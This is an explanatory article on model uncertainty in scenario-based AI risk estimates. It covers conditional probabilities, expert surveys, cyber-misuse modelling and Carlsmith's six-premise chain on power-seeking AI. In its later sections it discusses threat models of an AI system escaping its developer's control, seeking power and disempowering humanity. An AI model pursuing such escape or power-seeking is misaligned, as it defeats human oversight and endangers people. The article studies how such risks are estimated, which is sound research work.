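# Model uncertainty in scenario-based estimates of AI risk

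## What a conditional estimate of AI risk says

An estimate of AI risk is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a given harm, such as a large cyberattack, an engineered epidemic or the extinction of humanity. Company staff, forecasters, academics and regulators make such estimates to warn the public, decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release, or compare safeguards. Almost every estimate depends on assumptions about the pace of progress, the abilities of future AI systems and the safeguards around them. A conditional estimate is a probability given together with its assumptions. A scenario-based estimate is a set of conditional estimates for several possible courses of events, which can be combined into a weighted average if somebody needs a single figure.

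These estimates are also subject to model uncertainty. An analyst needs a model, such as a tree of events or a formula, to turn assumptions into a probability, and nobody knows which model is right for catastrophes that have never happened.

### Harm, period and conditions

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with human intentions, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate specifies a harm and a period, though the summary at the top of the same article gives the period as "this decade", which ends several years sooner. Hubinger stated no condition, but Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, reported that he was giving a personal view and considered the risk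 from today's AI models low. His figure therefore concerns AI systems that do not exist yet and must include some judgement about whether anyone will build them.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports two other estimates of 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, gives a 10% chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade. More than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance that AI causes over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. Financial losses alone would meet the experts' threshold, even if nobody died. Their estimate also doesn't cover the case where governments or companies do introduce more safeguards.

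Some survey questions also leave out the time period. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Respondents may have had different periods in mind, from the next thirty years to the whole future. The median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 2026 study put an adapted question, with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses, to the audience of an event at Harvard, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The study lists five possible reasons for the gap: the added condition, a self-selected audience, a different population, answers given in bins, and the two years between the surveys. Because the surveys differed in all these ways at once, comparing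 them can't show how much of the gap is due to the condition.

Definitions matter just as much for forecasts of AI capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that median dates moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the automation of labour instead of machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person.

### A condition inside a published forecast

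People can also leave out a condition when they repeat an estimate, even if the source states it clearly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents a survey of the institute's standing expert panel, run between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One topic was artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

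The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, also gave 80%, but their year was 2047.

It would be natural to shorten this to "experts see even odds of AGI by 2050". The odds are even only if agreement comes at some point before 2100, and the median expert sees a one-in-five chance that it does not. The conditional probability of an event A given a condition B is the share of B's probability in which A also happens:

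P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

Let A be agreement by 2050 and B agreement before 2100. A cannot happen without B, so "A and B" is the same as A, and P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The same multiplication gives unconditional probabilities of about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that in the late 2050s.

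The 40% is only an approximation, because the product of two medians is generally not the median of each expert's product. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 30%, 80% and 95% for agreement before 2100 and, in the same order, 50%, 20% and 90% for agreement by 2050 given that. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel, but the experts' unconditional probabilities for 2050 are 15%, 16% and 85.5%, with a median of 16%. If the same conditional answers are instead paired as 30% with 20%, 80% with 90% and 95% with 50%, the median becomes 47.5%. Multiplying means is also inaccurate when the experts who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner. The correct method is to multiply each expert's two answers before taking the median or mean.

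The event is agreement among panelists, which could come before or after the technology itself. A footnote to the institute's post words the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial AI system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

### Risk as scenarios, probabilities and consequences

A date for AGI is not yet a risk, since it names no harm. The definition of risk that many analysts start from comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

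R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, combined with the severity of the outcomes.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a thousand deaths have the same product, yet few people would call them the same risk. They proposed arranging the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst one downwards. The resulting curve shows the probability of at least as much damage as any given level.

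An estimate with a harm threshold is one point on such a curve. California's SB 53, for example, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). The MIT experts' threshold is much higher, and extinction is at the far end of the curve. Over the same period and under the same conditions, extinction cannot be more likely than a million deaths, because it includes a million deaths. The two 10% figures in NDTV's article are consistent with this because they come from different people and cover different periods, but they are not interchangeable.

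Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" only for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge, so a probability can apply to an event that can happen only once. To give the probability scale a meaning, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone who is as confident that an event will happen as they are of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives that event a probability of 0.632.

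On this view, risk depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have seen no risk in reaching for his mail, while anyone who knew about the snake would have seen a large one. They also quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that every probability depends on a background of other propositions. Strictly speaking, then, every estimate is conditional. Analysts cannot write out all their beliefs, so they have to pick the conditions that are in real doubt and would change the estimate.

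Jaynes added that two people with the same background knowledge must assign the same probabilities. This claim is harder to accept for AI, where well-informed people give widely different estimates. Some theorists also deny that evidence always determines a single probability.

### An invented example

The following example and all its numbers are invented. An analyst wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2035, defined as an event in which the misuse or uncontrolled behaviour of AI systems kills at least one million people. The analyst distinguishes three background scenarios, which are mutually exclusive courses the world may take. The probability of each scenario is its scenario weight, and the probability of the catastrophe if that scenario comes true is the conditional risk.

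| Background scenario (invented) | Scenario weight | Conditional risk | Weight × risk | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2% |
| Fast progress, strong safeguards | 0.3 | 1% | 0.30% | 13% |
| Fast progress, weak safeguards | 0.2 | 10% | 2.00% | 85% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 2.35% | 100% |

The bottom line follows from the law of total probability. If the scenarios S₁, …, Sₙ exclude one another and together cover every possibility, the probability of a harm H is

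P(H) = P(S₁) × P(H | S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(H | Sₙ).

Both requirements are necessary because overlapping scenarios would count some of the risk twice, and a gap between them would leave some out. A background scenario differs from a threat pathway, which is the sequence of events that leads to the harm, such as criminals using an AI system to design a pathogen. Many authors, including Touzet and colleagues, also call such a sequence a scenario. Several pathways can occur in the same world, so one cannot simply add their probabilities.

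In this invented world, the risk is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, depending on which scenario occurs. The 2.35% total is an average across the scenarios, used because people don't know which one will occur. The total is much more sensitive to some conditional risks than to others. Doubling the risk under slow progress raises the total from 2.35% to 2.40%, while doubling the risk under weak safeguards raises it to 4.35%. Weak safeguards account for 85% of the total, so an analyst with limited time should spend most of it on that scenario.

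That 85% is the conditional probability that progress was fast and safeguards were weak, given that the catastrophe happened, whereas the 10% is the probability of the catastrophe given fast progress and weak safeguards. People often confuse the two, and doing so here would make the catastrophe seem more than eight times as likely in the third background scenario as the analyst thinks it is.

The table may overstate how much a government could reduce risk by requiring strong safeguards. Going by the table, the total would fall to 0.55% if every fast world with weak safeguards had strong ones instead. This assumes that safeguards imposed by law would work as well as those the analyst had in mind for the second row. Developers in those second-row worlds may have been careful anyway, and some of the lower risk may come from that care.

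### Four kinds of doubt

In AI, "model" usually means the trained network behind a product such as a chatbot, but in risk analysis it means the structure, such as a tree, network or formula, that turns inputs into a probability or a size of harm. Jackson and colleagues avoid confusion by calling the analyst's structure a "risk model" and by assessing "AI systems", which include the tools and interfaces around the trained network. Model uncertainty here means doubt about which risk model, if any, is right, not how sure a chatbot is of its answers.

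Model uncertainty is one of four kinds of doubt behind the invented 2.35%, and they call for different remedies. Some of the doubt comes from chance. Even if the analyst knew that exactly one in ten worlds with fast progress and weak safeguards ends in the catastrophe, they would not know whether this world is one of them, and further study of the frequency would not help.

In practice, the 10% is a judgement based on inputs such as how many groups would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Evidence reduces uncertainty about the values of those inputs. Touzet and colleagues describe the statistical form of this uncertainty as estimation error, the error that comes from inferring something about a large population from a limited sample.

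They contrast it with approximation error, the gap between the world and a simplified representation of it, which remains however much data one collects. Model uncertainty concerns this gap. Their example is an AI system that detects phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. A naive risk model treats each attack as an independent repetition of the last, although real attackers learn from their failures. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 9.5%. If the probability instead climbs steadily from 0.1% to 1% by the hundredth attempt, the chance is about 42%. Both risk models give the same probability for the first attempt, so more precise data about that attempt would not help the analyst choose between them.

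The scenario weights express the remaining doubt about which background scenario will come true. Unlike doubt about the risk model, this doubt may shrink well before 2035, as people see how fast AI progresses and what safeguards companies adopt. If progress turns out to be fast and safeguards weak, the analyst's estimate should move from 2.35% towards 10%, even if nobody has learned anything new about how AI systems cause harm. An analyst who had published only the total would then seem to have changed their mind, even though the 10% had been in their table from the start.

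## Choosing the scenarios

Vivid stories about the future rarely produce background scenarios that are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, because stories tend to share features and leave out ordinary outcomes. Starting from questions with definite answers is easier.

### Background scenarios

In the invented example, the analyst could first ask whether any AI system can do a month of a software engineer's work without help by the end of 2030. If not, the world counts as slow progress. If so, the analyst asks whether all the countries where companies build such systems require an outside safety test before release. Safeguards count as strong if they all do, and weak otherwise. Each question has only two possible answers, so the three scenarios don't overlap and cover every possibility. The analyst could also split slow progress by its safeguards, but its conditional risk is only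 0.1%, so the split would barely change the total risk.

A list that covers every possibility on paper can still mislead, though. "Slow progress" now includes a world where war destroys the chip factories and a world where the breakthrough comes in early 2031, which leaves almost five years for a catastrophe. The analyst's 0.1% probably fits neither world. It would be more honest to keep "slow progress" for the worlds the analyst has thought about and add a residual scenario for everything the named scenarios leave out.

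Suppose the residual gets a weight of 5% and the other weights shrink in proportion. The named scenarios then contribute 95% of the old total, or 2.23%. The residual adds between zero and five percentage points, depending on its conditional risk, so the total lies between 2.2% and 7.2%. Few people would defend either extreme, but a residual with a small weight can add more to the total than all the named scenarios together. Probability bounds, discussed later, offer a formal way to handle the residual.

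### Threat pathways

Since several threat pathways can occur in the same world, the analyst needs the probability of their union, meaning that at least one of them occurs. For two pathways, A and B, this is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction keeps worlds in which both happen from counting twice. The invented catastrophe can come about through misuse or through uncontrolled behaviour, so the analyst might split the conditional risks like this:

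| Background scenario (invented) | Scenario weight | Misuse | Uncontrolled behaviour | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.05% | about 0 | 0.1% |
| Fast progress, strong safeguards | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.5% | about 0 | 1% |
| Fast progress, weak safeguards | 0.2 | 6% | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | 1.375% | 1.175% | 0.2% | 2.35% |

Simply adding the two pathways' averages gives 2.55%, which is too high by the 0.2% for worlds where both occur.

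Analysts often don't know the overlap and assume that the pathways are independent. The probability of at least one is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for alternative routes to one goal, such as entering a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. Applied to the averages in the bottom row, the formula gives 2.53%, because independent events this rare would coincide only 0.016% of the time. The overlap in the table is about twelve times larger, since both pathways are likely mainly in the same background scenario. Combining the pathways inside each scenario before averaging removes only part of the error here, because the analyst thinks the pathways tend to occur together even under weak safeguards.

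If nothing is assumed about how the pathways overlap, the probability that at least one occurs can be anywhere between the probability of the most likely pathway and the sum of all the pathways' probabilities, capped at 100%. With many pathways, that range can be very wide.

### The 272-expert study

The 10% estimate that NDTV attributed to the MIT AI Risk Initiative comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study covering 24 overlapping risk areas. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

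For each risk area they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Besides the deaths and losses in NDTV's account, the catastrophic level included intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this under two background scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

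Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 areas had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. Under pragmatic mitigations, five areas stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at or above 5%. The five were environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and three of the areas in the table below.

| Risk area | Catastrophe under business as usual | Catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations |
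|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems whose abilities, such as deception or weapons design, could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or goals that conflict with people's. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The taxonomy they borrowed places each documented risk in the most relevant area, but its areas can overlap.

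The 24 areas therefore behave like threat pathways, and their probabilities can't be added up. Eighteen areas at 10% each would come to 180%. If the areas were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe from those eighteen would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that at least one catastrophe is highly likely, because they never asked for this joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the averages were one person's beliefs, they would imply only that the probability of at least one catastrophe is between 21.5% and 100%. This is a simplification, since between 34 and 163 experts rated each area and the group varied. NDTV's 10% is a level that many separate areas reached, not the panel's estimate for AI as a whole. Going by the panel's averages, the overall figure under business as usual would be at least twice as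 high.

The labels of the two background scenarios are also open to interpretation. Saeri and colleagues kept the descriptions short because they feared that a more specific version, such as spending a given percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear even to specialists. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One may have pictured voluntary testing by companies and another a licensing law. If so, the fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is an average over several unstated policies, and a government could not tell from it which policy to adopt. The experts also didn't assess which safeguards would work.

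The two scenarios also don't cover every possibility. Governments could halt the development of the most advanced AI systems, or companies could drop existing safeguards, and either might put the risk from dangerous capabilities outside the range of 12% to 21.5%. Nobody assigned weights to the scenarios either, so the study contains two sets of conditional estimates but no unconditional estimate.

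### From 560 attacks to nine

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, chose a few narrow threat pathways and modelled each in detail. The methodology by Murray and colleagues describes a cyberattack in terms of its actor, target and type of attack (the "vector"). For actors, they use a scale from the research institute RAND that runs from OC1, an amateur's attempt, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. They take targets, such as banks and hospitals, from government lists of critical infrastructure, and types of attack from research on real incidents. In their example, there are 560 possible combinations of the three.

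Nobody could model every scenario, since experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete the estimates for one. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) narrowed the choice by first grouping the infrastructure sectors into four kinds of target. They also replaced some attack types, such as phishing, with fuller sequences, because each was only one step of an attack. They then favoured attacks with a long record and removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking power plants. They also removed near-duplicates and attacks to which they expected AI to add almost nothing.

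That left nine scenarios, whose inputs the team later linked to AI systems' test results. In these scenarios, hobbyists commit fraud by phishing. More capable criminals steal data or login details, overload websites, or hold companies' data to ransom. The most skilled attackers sabotage infrastructure or spy for states. The ransom and sabotage scenarios each have a small-target version and a large-target version, to test whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims.

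Each selection rule affects what the results can show. Six of the nine scenarios involve the same kind of target, organisations with money or valuable data. None involves transport or emergency services, one of the team's own four kinds of target. In seven of the nine, Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of the time raised the risk. The team had already left out attacks where they expected AI to have no effect, so seven in nine is not an estimate of the share of all kinds of cyberattack that AI makes worse.

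Relying on history also favours familiar attacks. Experts told Murray and colleagues that AI might bring a new actor, target and vector at once, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm. In their methodology, written in December 2025, Murray and colleagues reply that such combinations are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. This argument is weaker over longer periods, so the analyst in the invented example, whose estimate runs to the end of 2035, could not rely on it.

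Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative to picking from known attacks, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues. Assessors work through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions open to it and the parts of society it affects, and ask how each could contribute to harm. This can reveal hazards with no precedent, but it can also produce far more scenarios than anyone could estimate. Murray and colleagues call the choice among them potentially overwhelming.

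### What a partial list can show

SaferAI's researchers do not claim to have estimated the total risk. Experts needed detailed scenarios to give credible estimates, so the team gave up breadth. Each scenario is also incomplete. When a scenario includes alternative routes, risk analysts often add a "leak", a probability that represents all the routes they have not modelled. If two known routes into a network succeed with probabilities of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 44%, assuming independence. A leak of 10% raises it to 49.6%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, while stating that they had not included every route.

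Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues concluded that many current methods may therefore give only lower bounds on risk. A total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high and the analyst has not scaled the listed weights up to total 100%. In the invented example with a 5% residual, the lower bound is the 2.23% that the named scenarios contribute. The original 2.35% is not a lower bound, because the true total would be smaller if the residual turned out to be harmless.

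A lower bound can be enough to show that a risk is too high. If a regulator tolerated at most a 1% chance of the invented catastrophe, 2.23% would exceed the limit however large the residual was. If the limit were 3%, a lower bound of 2.23% would not show whether the risk was acceptable, since the total could be as high as 7.2%. To show that an AI system is safe, a developer needs an upper bound, and a list of modelled attacks cannot provide one unless somebody also limits the risk from everything not on the list.

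Murray and colleagues suggest a way to apply a general risk limit to a small set of scenarios. The analyst works out how each modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents and scales the limit accordingly. For example, a scenario that accounts for a tenth of the risk in its category gets a tenth of the limit. But to know that share, the analyst needs some estimate of the risk from the rest of the category.

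Partial lists are more useful for ranking mitigations. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree widely about annual damage and still agree that one intervention is better than another. The ranking can still be wrong if a mitigation also affects unlisted pathways. Suppose a filter that recognises known attacks lowers the listed risk by 1 percentage point, while restricting access to the AI system lowers it by 0.6 points. The filter looks better, but if the restriction also removes 0.8 points of unlisted risk and the filter removes none, the restriction is better by 0.4 points. Analysts should therefore ask whether each mitigation would work against an attack nobody has thought of.

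### Signs of a bad partition

Jackson and colleagues found no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where analysts can draw on established taxonomies. An analyst can still test a list for faults, for example by writing a dozen short histories of the coming decade and asking two colleagues to assign each to a background scenario. If they disagree, their reasons will usually reveal the fault, such as overlapping scenarios that both fit the history or a vague label, like "strong safeguards", that the colleagues read differently.

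The analyst can also check for vague labels by imagining someone in 2036 with complete records of what happened. That person could tell whether a country had required outside safety tests, but not whether its efforts had been "pragmatic". Even a precise label can be hard to apply, because a country can pass a testing law and never enforce it. The analyst then has to decide whether the scenario depends on the law or on the tests.

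A scenario can also be so broad that its conditional risk averages over very different cases. The Delphi study's weapons and cyberattacks area includes both states' autonomous weapons programmes and individuals' misuse of ordinary AI tools. Saeri and colleagues accepted this breadth because finer categories would have given the experts too much work. An analyst with a shorter list can split the scenarios that matter most, such as fast progress with weak safeguards in the invented example, and leave the others broad.

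The residual needs attention if it has a large weight that nobody has examined, or if realistic events keep ending up in it. A scale of harm can also have gaps, just as a list of scenarios can. After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year. The level below, "severe", still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belonged to no level. Experts who expected losses of that size had to choose a neighbouring level, and any who chose "catastrophic" pushed up the probabilities the study reports.

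## Breaking a threat pathway into conditional steps

In the invented example, the analyst gave uncontrolled behaviour a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe under fast progress and weak safeguards. A number like that is hard to judge directly because nothing similar has ever happened. Judging the steps of the pathway one at a time may be easier.

### The chain rule

Suppose the analyst splits the pathway into three steps: an AI system escapes its developer's control, nobody stops it before it gains the means to kill on a large scale, and it then kills at least a million people. The analyst gives the first step a probability of 25%, the second 40% if the first has happened, and the third 50% if the first two have happened. Multiplying these gives a probability of 5% for the whole pathway.

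This multiplication is the chain rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

The rule holds whether or not the steps are independent, because the conditional probabilities already include any dependence between them. These probabilities are hard to estimate correctly. To arrive at the 40%, the analyst has to imagine that an AI system has already escaped and ask what else would probably be true. The developer was probably careless, and regulators may have missed warning signs, so both may also respond badly. An analyst who imagines today's world instead might answer 20%, which would halve the total to 2.5%.

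### Trees and networks

A chain is the simplest of several structures analysts use for threat pathways. An event tree starts from one event and splits at each later question, such as whether a safeguard works. Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a branch gives its probability, and adding the probabilities of all the branches that end in harm gives the risk. A single chain is one branch of such a tree, so an analyst who uses it alone treats every other branch as harmless.

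A fault tree starts from the harm and traces it back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, so the analyst multiplies their conditional probabilities. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, so the analyst calculates the probability that at least one occurs, as with alternative threat pathways.

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The network can represent one cause affecting several steps. Strong commercial demand, for example, could make companies more likely to build a risky AI system and also more likely to release it early. The drawback is the number of judgements required, since a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities and one with six such causes needs 64.

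### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report applies the chain rule to the whole path from today's technology to an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

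| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed ones seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
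| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he changed his mind about.

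Small changes to the steps have a large effect on the product. Subtracting ten percentage points from every step lowers the total to 1.6%. Adding ten points to every step, with the last one capped at 100%, raises it to 12.7%, about eight times as high. Yet few people could justify choosing 40% rather than 50% on a question like the third premise. Ten points also matter more on an unlikely step than on a likely one. Going from 40% to 50% raises the total by a quarter, and going from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth.

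When Carlsmith entered low and high estimates for every step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Drawing each step's probability at random from a range gave a narrower spread, but he warned that this misses some of the correlations between steps. Froolow later reanalysed the chain with a distribution for each step, which is relevant to how to combine different people's estimates.

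### Where reviewers disagree

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who thinks catastrophe is likely, gave his own figures for the six premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to assess the premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of their updated answers after a group discussion.

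| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| **Product of 1 to 3** | 20.8% | 76.5% | 41.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
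| **Product of 4 to 6** | 24.7% | 90.3% | 0.5% |
| **Product of all six** | 5.1% | 69% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises twice the combined probability that Carlsmith did, but their combined figure for what happens after companies deploy dangerous AI systems is about fifty times lower than his. The totals alone would suggest that they find the whole argument far-fetched. New evidence that such systems are hard to make safe would therefore do little to settle the dispute compared with evidence about whether people can contain a failure once it starts.

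Soares expects few AI failures that do a trillion dollars of damage without killing everyone, because he thinks AI systems could pass quickly from being too weak to cause that much damage to being strong enough to kill everyone. He also expects society to waste any warning it gets, and points to how little the coronavirus pandemic changed the control of dangerous biological research. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but noted the strong reactions to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He also thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that continued the research.

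The sixth premise asks how bad permanent disempowerment would be. Carlsmith regards this as substantially a matter of ethics, so skill in forecasting may not help much with it. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% raises the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so this premise explains little of the gap.

The superforecasters' answers also seem inconsistent. When Good Judgment asked for the probability that all six premises are true, the median was 1%, five times the product of the medians for each step. As in the AGI survey, multiplying medians could explain the gap. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, half their figure for Carlsmith's first premise. The definitions differ, so both answers could be right, but Carlsmith doubted that the difference justified so large a gap.

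### Do long chains give low answers?

Soares thinks the length of a chain can determine its result, because people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. With every step at 50%, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, whatever the subject. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, a name from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Carlsmith's 5% is equivalent to six steps at about 61% each. To reach even odds of catastrophe in six steps, he would have needed an average of about 89% per step.

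The chain rule gives the right answer when the inputs are right, but according to Soares, people don't raise the probabilities of later events enough. If the first few events on a list come true, whoever wrote the list probably understood something about how the world works, and the remaining events become more likely. Model uncertainty should therefore shrink as one moves along the chain.

An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose somebody gives a 20% chance that Carlsmith's way of thinking about AI is broadly right, in which case each of six steps has a probability of 95%. Otherwise each step has a probability of 40%. The first step then has a probability of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%. If the person gives 51% to all six steps, the product is 1.8%. The correct total is

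0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 15%.

The difference arises because each step that comes true is evidence for the first view. After one step, the probability of the next rises to 60%, and by the sixth step it is 92%. Someone who has not worked through these updates would probably find 92% overconfident for an event so late in a speculative chain.

Dependence can also work in the opposite direction. If a trillion dollars of damage frightens governments into shutting down dangerous AI systems, the fourth premise makes the fifth less likely, and ignoring the link would make the total too high. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said he was considering a stronger positive link between those two premises. He saw less of a link among how hard it is to make AI systems safe, how soon they arrive, and how well society responds, and the best common factor he could suggest was that Yudkowsky might be right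 about AI in general.

The evidence on the bias is weak. Soares compared his own answers and got 77% from a three-step version of the argument but 69% from the six-step version, although he was choosing numbers off the cuff. Carlsmith also tried three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledged that this was a poor test because he was already used to thinking in six premises. The gap between the superforecasters' 1% and 0.2% is in the direction Soares would predict, but it could come from multiplying medians. A better test would give similar groups of forecasters chains of different lengths for the same event, preferably one whose outcome they would soon learn.

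The second complaint about chains is that they omit other routes to the same harm. Carlsmith accepts that his estimate is a lower bound for this reason. For example, somebody might build the AI systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. But he doubts that the omitted routes account for close to half of the risk, because almost every catastrophe scenario involving power-seeking AI passes through most of his premises. If they did account for half, his estimate would rise from 5% to 10%.

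Carlsmith also defends long chains, because an argument with few steps can hide how many things must happen for its conclusion to be true, and because some predictions do require many separate events. His example is the prediction that a person will win the lottery and shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Breaking that prediction into parts shows why it deserves a tiny probability. For events with a common cause, he recommends making the cause a separate step. If Donald Trump's chance of a presidential nomination depends mainly on whether he is an effective campaigner, a forecaster should first estimate the probability that he is, then include the chance that he is nominated even if he isn't.

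Before estimating the three steps, the analyst in the invented example could ask whether governments could shut down an escaped AI system within days, since the answer affects both later steps. The analyst could also estimate the probability of the whole pathway directly and compare it with the product of the three step estimates. A large gap would be a reason to recheck the conditional estimates, though it wouldn't show which figure is wrong.

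### Listing the routes to survival

An analyst can ask how people could avoid a catastrophe instead of how one could happen. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four routes to survival. In a "technical plateau", science never produces extremely powerful AI systems. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research that would lead to them. In the other two, such systems exist, but either their goals keep them from destroying humanity ("alignment") or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones ("oversight").

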